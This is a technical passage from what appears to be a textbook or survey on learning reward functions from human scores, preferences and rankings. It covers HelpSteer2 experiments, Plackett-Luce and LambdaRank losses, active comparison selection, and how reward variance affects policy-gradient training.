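Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward on the preferences. Its correlation with the number of edits a translation needed was −0.13, weaker than the −0.22 for the reward trained on scores. The gap grew slightly when the researchers replaced the students' labels with ones computed from reference translations, to −0.26 for scores and −0.13 for preferences, so unreliable students don't explain it.

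One likely reason is that 800 scores contain more information than 400 comparisons. Another is that the test ranked 1,314 translations in a single list, so it compared translations of different sentences. Preferences between translations of the same sentence don't determine how rewards should compare across sentences, so a reward learned from them could do badly on this test even if it ranked each sentence's translations correctly.

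The translation systems trained with each reward are a fairer comparison. The preference-based reward raised BLEU by 0.8 points and the score-based one by 1.1. Scores still did better, but by much less than one would expect from the correlations.

### HelpSteer2-Preference: both labels for the same responses

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference to compare the two kinds of label on the same language-model responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and scored each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better response and said how much better it was, on the three-step scale described earlier. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. Under the guidelines, they were to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter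 response if the two were otherwise equal.

The filtering described earlier uses the three most similar judgements of each pair. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response, the three closest would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the researchers would drop the pair. Filtering left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. The remaining preferences have a kappa of 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores, but this doesn't show that people give preferences more reliably, because the filtering also removed pairs without a clear winner.

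Preferences and scores matched far better than in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90. But here the same people gave both labels in one sitting while looking at both responses, so their scores were partly comparisons.

When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, the annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that preferences capture differences too fine for a five-point scale. The filtering could explain some of these cases. If annotators saw no difference and picked "slightly better" for one side at random, three annotators would all pick the same side a quarter of the time. Among five annotators, at least three would always pick the same side, and the filter would keep those three. The rule about shorter responses could also produce consistent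 preferences.

The training results are better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.1 model with the Bradley-Terry losses compared earlier and with regression, fitting the helpfulness scores with squared error. The table gives the RewardBench results.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
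| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Reward functions learned from scores did 1.5 points better than those learned from plain preferences, but including the strength of each preference nearly eliminated the difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the kind of label matters little as long as training uses all the information in it.

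Training on scores first and then on preferences gave the best result. To check whether the preferences added anything, the researchers repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the helpfulness scores instead, which gave 92.9, no better than regression alone. Training on preferences first and scores second gave only 92.2. The researchers attribute this to the scale of Bradley-Terry rewards, which can range from about −35 to 5, so a model trained on them starts far from the 0-to-4 scale of the scores.

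These differences are small, and the way Wang and colleagues selected their models makes them less certain. For each method, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the best result. Choosing models by their test scores raises every score a little and could reorder methods that are less than a point apart.

They also trained policies on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares responses, the starting model scored 38.1. Training on real preferences raised the score to 40.4, while training on pairs derived from scores lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a similar test with harder requests, both lowered the score, from 55.7 to 52.8 with real preferences and to 47.7 with derived pairs. Pairs derived from scores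 seem to be a poor substitute for asking people which response they prefer.

### A much larger gap in smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same two sets of labels. Regression on scores did better than training on preferences for 15 of the 16 models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and 01.AI, by 2.8 to 23.4 points on RewardBench. The table gives some examples.

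| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.9 | 56.8 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 74.1 |

Ahrabian and colleagues say the gap is much smaller for stronger models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, but their figures don't support this well. The gaps for those two models are 15.8 and 10.4 points, compared with an average of about 13 for the 16 models.

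### Why the two studies differ

Some of the smaller models had probably not finished learning from the preferences. Their Bradley-Terry training made one pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates, while regression made two passes through roughly 20,000 scored responses, or about 600 updates. Phi-3-mini got only 65% of the ordinary chat pairs right with Bradley-Terry, compared with 96% with regression and 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues used even fewer updates with their 70-billion-parameter model and still reached 91.5%, so a large model may need far fewer examples to learn the task. Smaller models would need more pairs. Extra passes through the same pairs are unlikely to help, because Wang and colleagues found that a second pass led to overfitting.

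The data were also less closely matched than they seem. The regression models learned from every scored response, while the Bradley-Terry models learned only from the pairs left after filtering. A regression model learns from equal scores that two responses are about equally good. The RankNet loss could use ties in the same way, but both studies left them out. Ahrabian and colleagues also used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the strength of a preference and had performed worse than regression in the larger model too.

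Moreover, their winning method, regression, also used some preference data. Each regression model predicted five qualities, but RewardBench requires a single number per response. To combine the five predictions, the researchers searched for the weights that best reproduced human preferences on a separate set of pairs.

RewardBench limits what either study can show. It tests only whether a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher reward, so it doesn't measure whether the size of the difference is right or whether rewards are comparable across prompts. Reward models can also exploit its flaws. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the correct answers to its maths problems are formatted differently from the wrong ones. They consider the benchmark no longer relevant for the best reward models, some of which score above 95%.

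They chose preferences with strengths for their own dataset. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor, with judgements from over 6,400 annotators. They again left out pairs with an average preference of zero and trained with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. They didn't compare this with regression, so their choice is not new evidence against scores.

A model's score can depend more on which pairs it learns from than on how many there are. On RM-Bench, a harder test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model scored 77.3% when trained on HelpSteer2-Preference and 78.5% when trained on all the new data. It scored 82.4% when trained on only the multilingual fifth of the new data.

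A high score on such a test doesn't guarantee a good policy. The multilingual reward model was the best Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena Hard. A reward model trained on the other parts of the dataset scored 79.9% on RM-Bench, and its policy scored 87.0 on Arena Hard. The two policies were trained on different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Neither study based on HelpSteer2 trained policies on score-based and preference-based rewards from the same base model, so a lead of one or two points on RewardBench may not lead to a better policy.

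### Can preferences show how much better an output is?

The main argument for scores is that a preference doesn't say how much better the winner is. Suppose that two policies each answer three requests, and that the true quality of their answers on a ten-point scale is as follows:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First poem | 7 | 6 |
| Second poem | 7 | 6 |
| Safe dose of a medicine | 1 | 9 |

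Raters who compare the answers will prefer A twice and B once, even though A's average quality is 5 and B's is 7. If the answers about the medicine had qualities of 5 and 6, the preferences would be the same but A would have the higher average. No number of perfectly reliable comparisons can distinguish these two cases.

This wouldn't matter if a policy could produce the best answer to every request, because the order of the answers would then be enough. But a single policy for all requests often has to make trade-offs. Its capacity is limited, and if training penalises it for moving away from the starting model, improving more on poems may mean improving less on medical questions. RELIS avoids trade-offs between inputs by training a separate policy for each one.

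The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often raters agree, which is not the same as how much the difference matters. If 99% of raters prefer a poem without a typing error to the same poem with one, the model's scores for the two versions differ by about 4.6 points. If only 70% prefer the safer of two answers about a medicine, because the rest don't notice that it is safer, the gap is about 0.85. The typing error then counts more than five times as much as the safety of the answer.

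Scores are better than preferences for setting a fixed standard. In HelpSteer2, a regression model's predictions stay close to the original scale, from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can discard every response below 3. The rewards from the best Bradley-Terry model, which learns from preferences, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

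However, ordinary scores only partly solve the problem of trade-offs. A helpfulness score measures how well a response answers its own prompt, so a useless poem and a dangerous answer about a medicine can both get a 0. Preference strengths have the same limitation. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a correct response is "much better" than an incorrect one, whatever the question. To capture the difference in stakes, raters would need a scale that applies across prompts.

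If raters' errors are independent, averaging over more raters reduces them, so noise alone is a reason to collect more scores. The usual objection to the argument for scores is that people's judgements of size are too noisy to be worth much. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one person's score differed from the rounded average of three other people's by 1.08 points on average, which is a large error on a seven-point scale where about 80% of responses scored above 4.

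Rating habits that annotators share are harder to remove. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one company often called a response "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If training is the cause, the same label means different things in different parts of the dataset, and hiring more annotators from the same companies won't fix that.

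The scaled loss may have succeeded mainly because the strengths marked which labels to trust, rather than because they were informative despite the noise. RewardBench results can't rule this out because the benchmark doesn't measure the size of the difference between two rewards. Wang and colleagues note in their work on HelpSteer2 that annotators probably make more mistakes when the preference is slight, so giving slight preferences less weight also reduces the influence of mistaken labels. The margin loss, which uses the strength to set how far apart the two rewards should be, did no better than the plain loss when training started from scratch.

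## Ranked lists and chosen comparisons: more information from each label

A pairwise preference carries at most one bit of information, so learning a reward can take thousands of them. Developers can get more information from each label by asking people to rank several outputs at once, or by choosing more carefully which outputs people judge.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of three or more outputs. It treats a rater as choosing the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the end of the list. At each step, the chance of picking an output is e^r for that output divided by the sum of e^r over all the outputs still available. The probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, yₖ, from best to worst, is the product of these chances:

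P = ∏ e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rᵢ₊₁ + … + e^rₖ), for i from 1 to k.

Suppose summaries A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665. B then comes second with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.731. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the complete reversal has a probability of about 0.024. With only two outputs, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that A ranks above B is 0.731, whatever else is on the list.

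Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, a loss of 0.721 for the correct order. In web search this method is called ListMLE (Xia and others, 2008), and it needs only the order of the items. ListNet (Cao and others, 2007) needs a score for each item. It computes the probability that each item would come first if the oracle's scores were the rewards, then trains the reward function so that the learned rewards give similar probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give targets of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The scale of the scores matters, because 20, 10 and 0 would put almost all the probability on the first item.

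### Breaking a ranking into pairs

Many developers collect rankings but don't use the Plackett-Luce formula. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss.

This treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, but the loss counts the third preference as new evidence. In the example, multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471, slightly less than the true 0.486. These products sum to 0.873 over all six possible rankings, because the remaining 0.127 is the probability of circular preferences, which can't occur in a ranking.

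When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response appeared in several training steps, and this repetition made the reward model overfit in a single pass. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under these assumptions, both methods find the right weights with enough data, but on large datasets the full Plackett-Luce likelihood needs fewer rankings to reach the same precision.

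The difference may be small. If all the outputs are equally good and each has its own reward, the variance formulas of Zhu and colleagues simplify enough to work out by hand:

| Outputs in the ranking | Pairs it implies | Independent random comparisons it is worth | Extra rankings needed if broken into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 15% |

A ranking of five outputs therefore contains about as much information as five or six separate comparisons, even though it orders ten pairs. Picking only the best output gives much less. In the same setting, a best-of-four choice, the kind of label Ziegler and colleagues collected, contains as much information as 1.5 comparisons, while a full ranking of four contains as much as 3.8.

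Breaking rankings into pairs can also be safer when the Plackett-Luce model is wrong. Suppose half of all readers prefer bullet-point summaries to prose, the other half prefer prose, and they all rank one bullet-point summary and two nearly identical prose summaries. The bullet-point summary comes first for half the readers and last for the rest, so it wins half its comparisons, and the pairwise loss gives all three summaries the same reward. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the full rankings gives the bullet-point summary a reward 0.25 lower than the other two. If readers name only their favourite, its reward is 0.69 higher, because readers who prefer prose divide their choices between two summaries. Near-duplicates are common when one language model writes all the responses, and this bias could easily outweigh an efficiency gain of 4% to 15%.

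### Putting more weight on the top

Neither the pairwise loss nor the Plackett-Luce likelihood directly targets a measure such as NDCG, in which mistakes at the top of the list cost the most. LambdaRank, which Burges describes as a development of RankNet, does this by changing the gradients. It sorts the items by their current scores and calculates how much NDCG would change if each pair swapped places. It then multiplies the force on the pair by that amount:

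force = (1 − p) × |change in NDCG|,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct order.

If the model puts the same five outputs, graded from 4 to 0, in the right order but gives them almost equal scores, p is about 0.5 for every pair. RankNet then pushes the top two outputs apart as hard as the bottom two. LambdaRank pushes the top two apart about 67 times as hard, because swapping them would change NDCG about 67 times as much as swapping the bottom two.

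LambdaRank uses the size of each jump in NDCG but never differentiates NDCG, so the jumps are not a problem. However, the method requires graded lists. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so every mistake is at the top of the list and the extra weighting makes little difference.

### Do longer lists teach a better reward?

Until recently, theory gave no support to the idea that longer rankings help. The error bounds that Zhu and colleagues proved for the full likelihood get worse as the list gets longer, although they suspected that their analysis was too loose. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, give what they believe is the first bound that improves with length. If a learner collects T rankings of K outputs each, and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the policy's expected reward falls short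 of the best possible by at most roughly

d / √(T·K),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a second term that shrinks faster as T grows. Going from two outputs to eight halves this bound. They also prove that no method can beat a gap of order d / (K√T) in the worst case, so lists might help even more than the first bound implies.

Both results count rankings and ignore the time they take. If ranking eight outputs takes four times as long as comparing two, the same budget pays for a quarter as many rankings, and the upper bound stays the same. The calculation for equally good outputs is more encouraging, because a ranking of five is worth 5.4 comparisons and requires only 2.5 times as much reading as one. But people also have to remember the outputs while they sort them. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings are a greater burden on annotators, and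 Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on two collections of questions whose candidate answers were ranked by an existing reward model. Longer lists improved performance in all three cases. On the artificial data, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than using the full likelihood. The researchers attributed this to approximations in how the full-likelihood version chose its lists, so the result doesn't contradict the theory about efficiency. The simulated rankings followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly and didn't get worse as the lists grew, though human rankings might.

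A model that interprets images is an appealing source of long rankings because it doesn't get tired. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing a task. In each of 182 rounds, they sent the model four requests with random pictures, then updated the reward and the policy. They trained five policies per method and task. The table gives the policies' average success rates in per cent.

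| Reward learned from | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Rankings of 3, broken into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Rankings of 4, broken into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rankings of 5, broken into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |
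| Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| The task's built-in reward | 86 | 100 | 88 | 91 |

The list methods showed the model up to two and a half times as many pictures as the pairwise method but had no consistent advantage. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one list length did about as well as the other methods, or better, on every task, but choosing the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours lists. The one apparent difference between Plackett-Luce and broken pairs, on Button Press with five pictures, wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.405). With only five policies per method and standard errors as high as 22 points, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

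Using one ranking per round instead of four reduced the number of requests but made training unreliable. On Drawer Open, with rankings of three, policies trained with the Plackett-Luce reward had an average success rate of 49%, and individual policies ranged from 0% to 85%. Training with single pairs led to a success rate of 89% but used four times as many requests.

### Choosing which outputs to label

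The simplest approach is to draw outputs at random. RELIS could use 100,000 random pairs because the labels came from ROUGE, but a person would spend much of their time comparing summaries where the winner is obvious or both are poor.

Sorting algorithms waste fewer comparisons. Quicksort puts 100 items in order with about 650 comparisons on average, out of 4,950 possible pairs. As the sorting goes on, it compares items that are closer in rank. Maystre and Grossglauser suggest running it repeatedly and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. In their experiments, this worked much better than comparing random pairs and as well as more elaborate selection methods, with far less computation.

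*Listwise Reward Estimation* applies a related idea to learning rewards for behaviour. It keeps a ranked list and places each new example by binary search, starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. This takes about two comparisons per example and ranks the new example against everything on the list. The method then trains on the pairs implied by the ranking. However, one mistake can produce several wrong labels. If a new example is better than all seven items on a list but wrongly loses to the middle one, it ends up below four items it should beat, even if every later answer is correct.

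Uncertainty sampling selects the outputs for which the current model's predictions are least certain. One version for summaries treats logistic(r) as the probability that a summary is good and shows the user the two summaries with probabilities closest to 0.5. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, point out that a probability of 0.5 can mean either that the learner has no information about a summary or that the summary has been through many comparisons and is mediocre. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish the two, so the user may keep judging mediocre summaries.

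Their solution has two parts. They replace the single reward with a Gaussian process, a model that gives every output an estimated reward and a margin of error. They then use Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best output without trying to rank all of them. One of their selection rules pairs the current favourite with the output that has the highest *expected improvement* over it. If the difference between a candidate's reward and the favourite's has mean m and standard deviation s, the expected improvement is

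m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and φ is the bell curve itself. Here are three candidates:

| Candidate | Mean difference from the favourite | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good, well known | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.017 |
| Somewhat worse, uncertain | −1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| Much worse, very uncertain | −4 | 2 | 0.017 |

A rule based only on uncertainty would choose the third candidate. Expected improvement would choose the second, which has a realistic chance of being much better than the favourite. Expected improvement makes sense when the user wants one good summary and doesn't care about the order of the bad ones. It is riskier if a policy will later explore widely, because the reward may be inaccurate for poor outputs that nobody compared.

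### Learning one user's reward from ten comparisons

Choosing comparisons well is most useful when a single person has to supply all the labels. Someone who needs a summary of Kennedy's childhood wants different facts from someone studying his assassination, so a reward learned from other people's labels may suit neither. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) describes APRIL, which learns a separate reward for each user and set of articles. Like RELIS, APRIL fits a reward first and then trains a policy on it, but it chooses which pairs of summaries to show the user and asks which is better in each pair.

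The main alternative at the time, SPPI, did not learn a reward. It used each preference to update the summariser directly, so every update needed another answer from the user. Such methods required several thousand rounds even with simulated users who never made mistakes, and a comparable translation system needed hundreds of thousands. APRIL can train its policy for any number of attempts using its learned reward, without asking the user more questions.

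Gao and colleagues report that with ten rounds of interaction, APRIL produced better summaries than both SPPI and non-interactive systems, in tests with both simulated and real users. They also found that people gave reliable preferences between summaries, though agreement depended on how difficult the pair was. This limits what uncertainty sampling can achieve, because it tends to select the pairs people find hardest.

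Ten preferences can't determine a reward on their own, because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, while a set of articles can have billions of possible summaries. Most of the information has to come from elsewhere, such as features that already predict quality well. The first version of APRIL combined the user's answers with a hand-written reward after the questions had finished. Simpson and colleagues instead start with a general-purpose model's predictions and use the answers to revise them, which also helps the system avoid asking about obviously poor candidates.

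On questions from online forums, their system chose the best answer 25% more accurately, on average, than the next-best method after ten interactions. For summaries, they used up to 100 interactions and then trained a policy on the learned reward. They report better results than earlier interactive systems. In one example about the arrests of Chinese dissidents, the new system's summary covered more of the events in an expert's summary than one from APRIL's original method. The two systems differ in both the reward model and the way they choose pairs, so this comparison doesn't show how much Bayesian optimisation contributed.

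### Choosing comparisons for language-model rewards

Developers of language models usually want one reward function for all users and prompts, so they aim to learn its weights as accurately as possible. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses D-optimal design, a statistical method for making the estimated weights as precise as possible overall, to choose which sets of outputs people should rank. There are about 75 million ways to pick five outputs from 100 candidates, too many to check, so the algorithm improves its selection in steps and considers only a random sample of the possible sets at each step.

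Lee and colleagues choose a new set after every label. When they break rankings into pairs, the value of comparing two outputs is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (the difference between their features)²,

where p is the predicted chance that the first output wins, and differences count for more if earlier labels have revealed little about them. The algorithm starts with the most valuable pair and keeps adding outputs to the list as long as the average value doesn't fall.

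The first factor favours evenly matched pairs, and the second favours outputs that differ a lot. Suppose the reward has a single feature with a weight of 1, so the feature difference equals the reward difference. The value is 0.20 at a difference of 1, rises to about 0.44 at 2.4, and falls to 0.09 at 6. The best pair to compare is one where the better output wins about 92% of the time, which uncertainty sampling would miss if it only looked for 50–50 pairs.

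In tests on existing collections of answers, Lee and colleagues compared the lists their algorithm chose with random lists, using three responses per list. After 20,000 rankings, their algorithm's shortfall from the best possible reward was 24% smaller than that of random selection on one collection and 19% smaller on the other. It also beat the algorithm from Thekumparampil and colleagues by a wide margin, but that algorithm was designed for a single prompt and couldn't apply what it learned from one prompt to others.

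### Comparing responses to different prompts

In nearly all preference datasets, both responses answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that this restriction is not inherently necessary. If the reward is a function of an embedding that covers both prompt and response, any two prompt-response pairs can go into the Bradley-Terry loss. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to this case.

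The argument for comparing responses to different prompts is that it tends to produce clearer winners. Suppose response quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and average quality also has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, because some prompts are easier to answer well. The difference between two random responses then has a standard deviation of 1.41 if they answer the same prompt and 2 if they don't. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, they pick the truly better response about 73% of the time when the prompts are the same and 78% when they differ. This improvement assumes that quality has a common scale across prompts and that people make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is wider.

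Mixed comparisons could also put the rewards for different prompts on a common scale, which ordinary preference data can't do.

However, more accurate labels are not necessarily more useful. In the example, half the variance in quality comes from the prompts, so a reward model could predict many of the labels by learning which prompts are easy. But a policy doesn't control its prompt, so the reward model has to rank responses to the same prompt. Mixed comparisons help with that only if the same features explain quality within and between prompts.

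Sun and colleagues simulated both kinds of comparison and report benefits from mixing prompts. But their simulations assumed that raters could score any response to any prompt and made fewer errors when the gap between two responses' scores was wider.

With human raters, the first assumption is doubtful. Many people would say that there is no answer to whether a moving poem is better than a correct explanation of a tax rule. In the assumption's defence, annotators already rate helpfulness on a fixed scale for all kinds of prompts, which implies a comparison between responses to different prompts. Asking "which response does a better job of what its own prompt asked for?" would make that comparison explicit. But raters would have to read two prompts for every label, and they might still disagree more than they do about two responses to one prompt. The extra disagreement could cancel out the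 benefit of wider gaps in quality.

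## When a correct ranking is not a good enough reward

Learning to rank optimizes the order of items, but a policy trains on the reward values themselves. The correct order is enough for best-of-N sampling, as Sun and colleagues argue. They make the same claim for contextual bandits, where a program picks one option for each input and immediately receives its reward.

In a contextual bandit, a correct ranking is enough if the policy can learn to choose the best output for every input. It will choose that output whether the reward puts it ahead by 1 point or by 1,000. The RELIS theorem also describes this case, since it is stated entirely in terms of ranks. But many policies can't do this, and for them the sizes of the reward differences matter too.

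### Squaring the rewards

Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 5 and 9. One policy always produces the middle output and earns 5. Another produces the best output half the time and the worst half the time, so it earns 4.5 on average. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 25 and 81. The ranking of the outputs is the same, but the first policy now earns 25 and the second earns 40.5 on average, so training on the squared rewards would favour the second policy even though it is worse under the true rewards.

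A policy that could always produce the best output would do so under either reward. When the policy can't do this, for example because it can't tell in advance which of its risky attempts will succeed, squaring the rewards can change which policy has the higher average. With three or more different rewards, any change that keeps their order will reverse some comparison between the averages of two random policies, unless it only multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds a constant.

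Language models usually stay random, because they sample their words from a distribution. Training also tends to keep them random through the penalty for leaving the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) · exp(r(y, x) / β),

where ρ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model produces the three outputs equally often and β is 5. With the original rewards, the trained policy produces the best output 62% of the time. With their square roots (0, 2.2 and 3) the figure is 42%, and with their squares it is almost 100%. All three rewards rank the outputs identically.

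*Steered Not Stirred* analyses this kind of policy for small rewards or heavy penalties. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, prove that the divergence between the policy for the true reward and the policy for the learned one is then approximately

Var(true reward − learned reward) / (2β²),

with the variance taken over the starting model's outputs. An error that is the same for every output costs nothing, but errors that vary between outputs do, even if they never change the order. Rankings have a further disadvantage when the learned reward lacks some information about quality. The function that best fits the rankings then generally differs from the one that best predicts the true reward, and more rankings don't remove the difference.

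The reward values also matter because a single policy with shared parameters has to make trade-offs between prompts, as in the earlier example of poems and medical answers. A correct order within each prompt doesn't determine how to make those trade-offs.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even when the order would eventually be enough, training may take too long to get there. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace the delay to *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the outputs that the current policy produces for a prompt:

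Var(r) = E[(r(y, x) − average reward)²].

Reward variance equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two random outputs, so unlike pairwise accuracy, it depends on how far apart the rewards are.

The distance between rewards matters because language models usually learn from rewards through policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs and make those with above-average rewards more likely. The further a reward is above the average, the larger the increase. If every output the policy is likely to produce has nearly the same reward, the updates are tiny.

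Suppose a policy produces two summaries equally often. A reward that gives them 0.50 and 0.51 has a variance of 0.000025, and a reward that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a variance of 0.09. Both put the better summary first. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variances in the example differ by a factor of 3,600, so this lower bound is about 15 times larger for the first reward. The proof shows that low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the training objective small. The gradient therefore can't grow quickly, which rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration.

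A reward that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can therefore still make training arbitrarily slow. A reward that ranks almost no pairs correctly can work better if it gives one good output a much higher value than everything else. Training then makes that output common, and how long this takes depends on how likely the output was at the start. The best reward also depends on the policy, because a reward that gives clearly different values to one language model's likely outputs may give nearly equal values to another's.

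The proofs of these two results assume a policy with a separate parameter for every output, and all the proofs assume exact gradients. To test the theory on real language models, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several rewards. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the "true" reward. Five other rewards were learned from pairs of outputs. For some training prompts, the policy itself produced the pairs, and for the rest, the pairs came from an existing dataset. The share of each kind varied across the five rewards. A sixth reward kept the true order but squeezed the values together. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale.

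| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True order, squeezed values | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

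The squeezed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under a learned reward than under the true reward, and sometimes fell.

The next table shows how well each property of the six substitute rewards predicted the rise in true reward after one pass.

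| Property | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's outputs | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.940 | 0.828 |

Variance predicted the rise in the reward used for training almost perfectly (0.982 and 1.000). The evidence that it predicted true quality is weaker than the table suggests. With only six rewards, a Spearman correlation at least as strong as 0.714, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in seven. Variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs also ranked the five learned rewards in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from those five which property helped. The evidence for variance comes mostly from the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to separate the two properties. That reward shows that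 perfect accuracy isn't enough for fast learning.

Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold, but it also magnifies the noise in the sampled gradients. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling didn't change the pattern.

### Errors that help

Some mistakes in the reward, such as scoring a mediocre output too low, can speed up learning. Suppose a policy produces an excellent output with a reward of 1 in 1% of cases, a mediocre one with a reward of 0.5 in 30%, and worthless ones with a reward of 0 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.16. In the simplest model of policy-gradient training, the upward push on an output is its probability times its reward minus the average, which is 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084 for the excellent output and 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output gets about 12 times the push, so the policy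 may drift towards it.

If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre output a 0, the average reward falls to 0.01. The push on the mediocre output becomes slightly negative, and the push on the excellent output rises to 0.0099. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that mediocre outputs can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, so this kind of error can make true quality rise faster than training on the true reward would.

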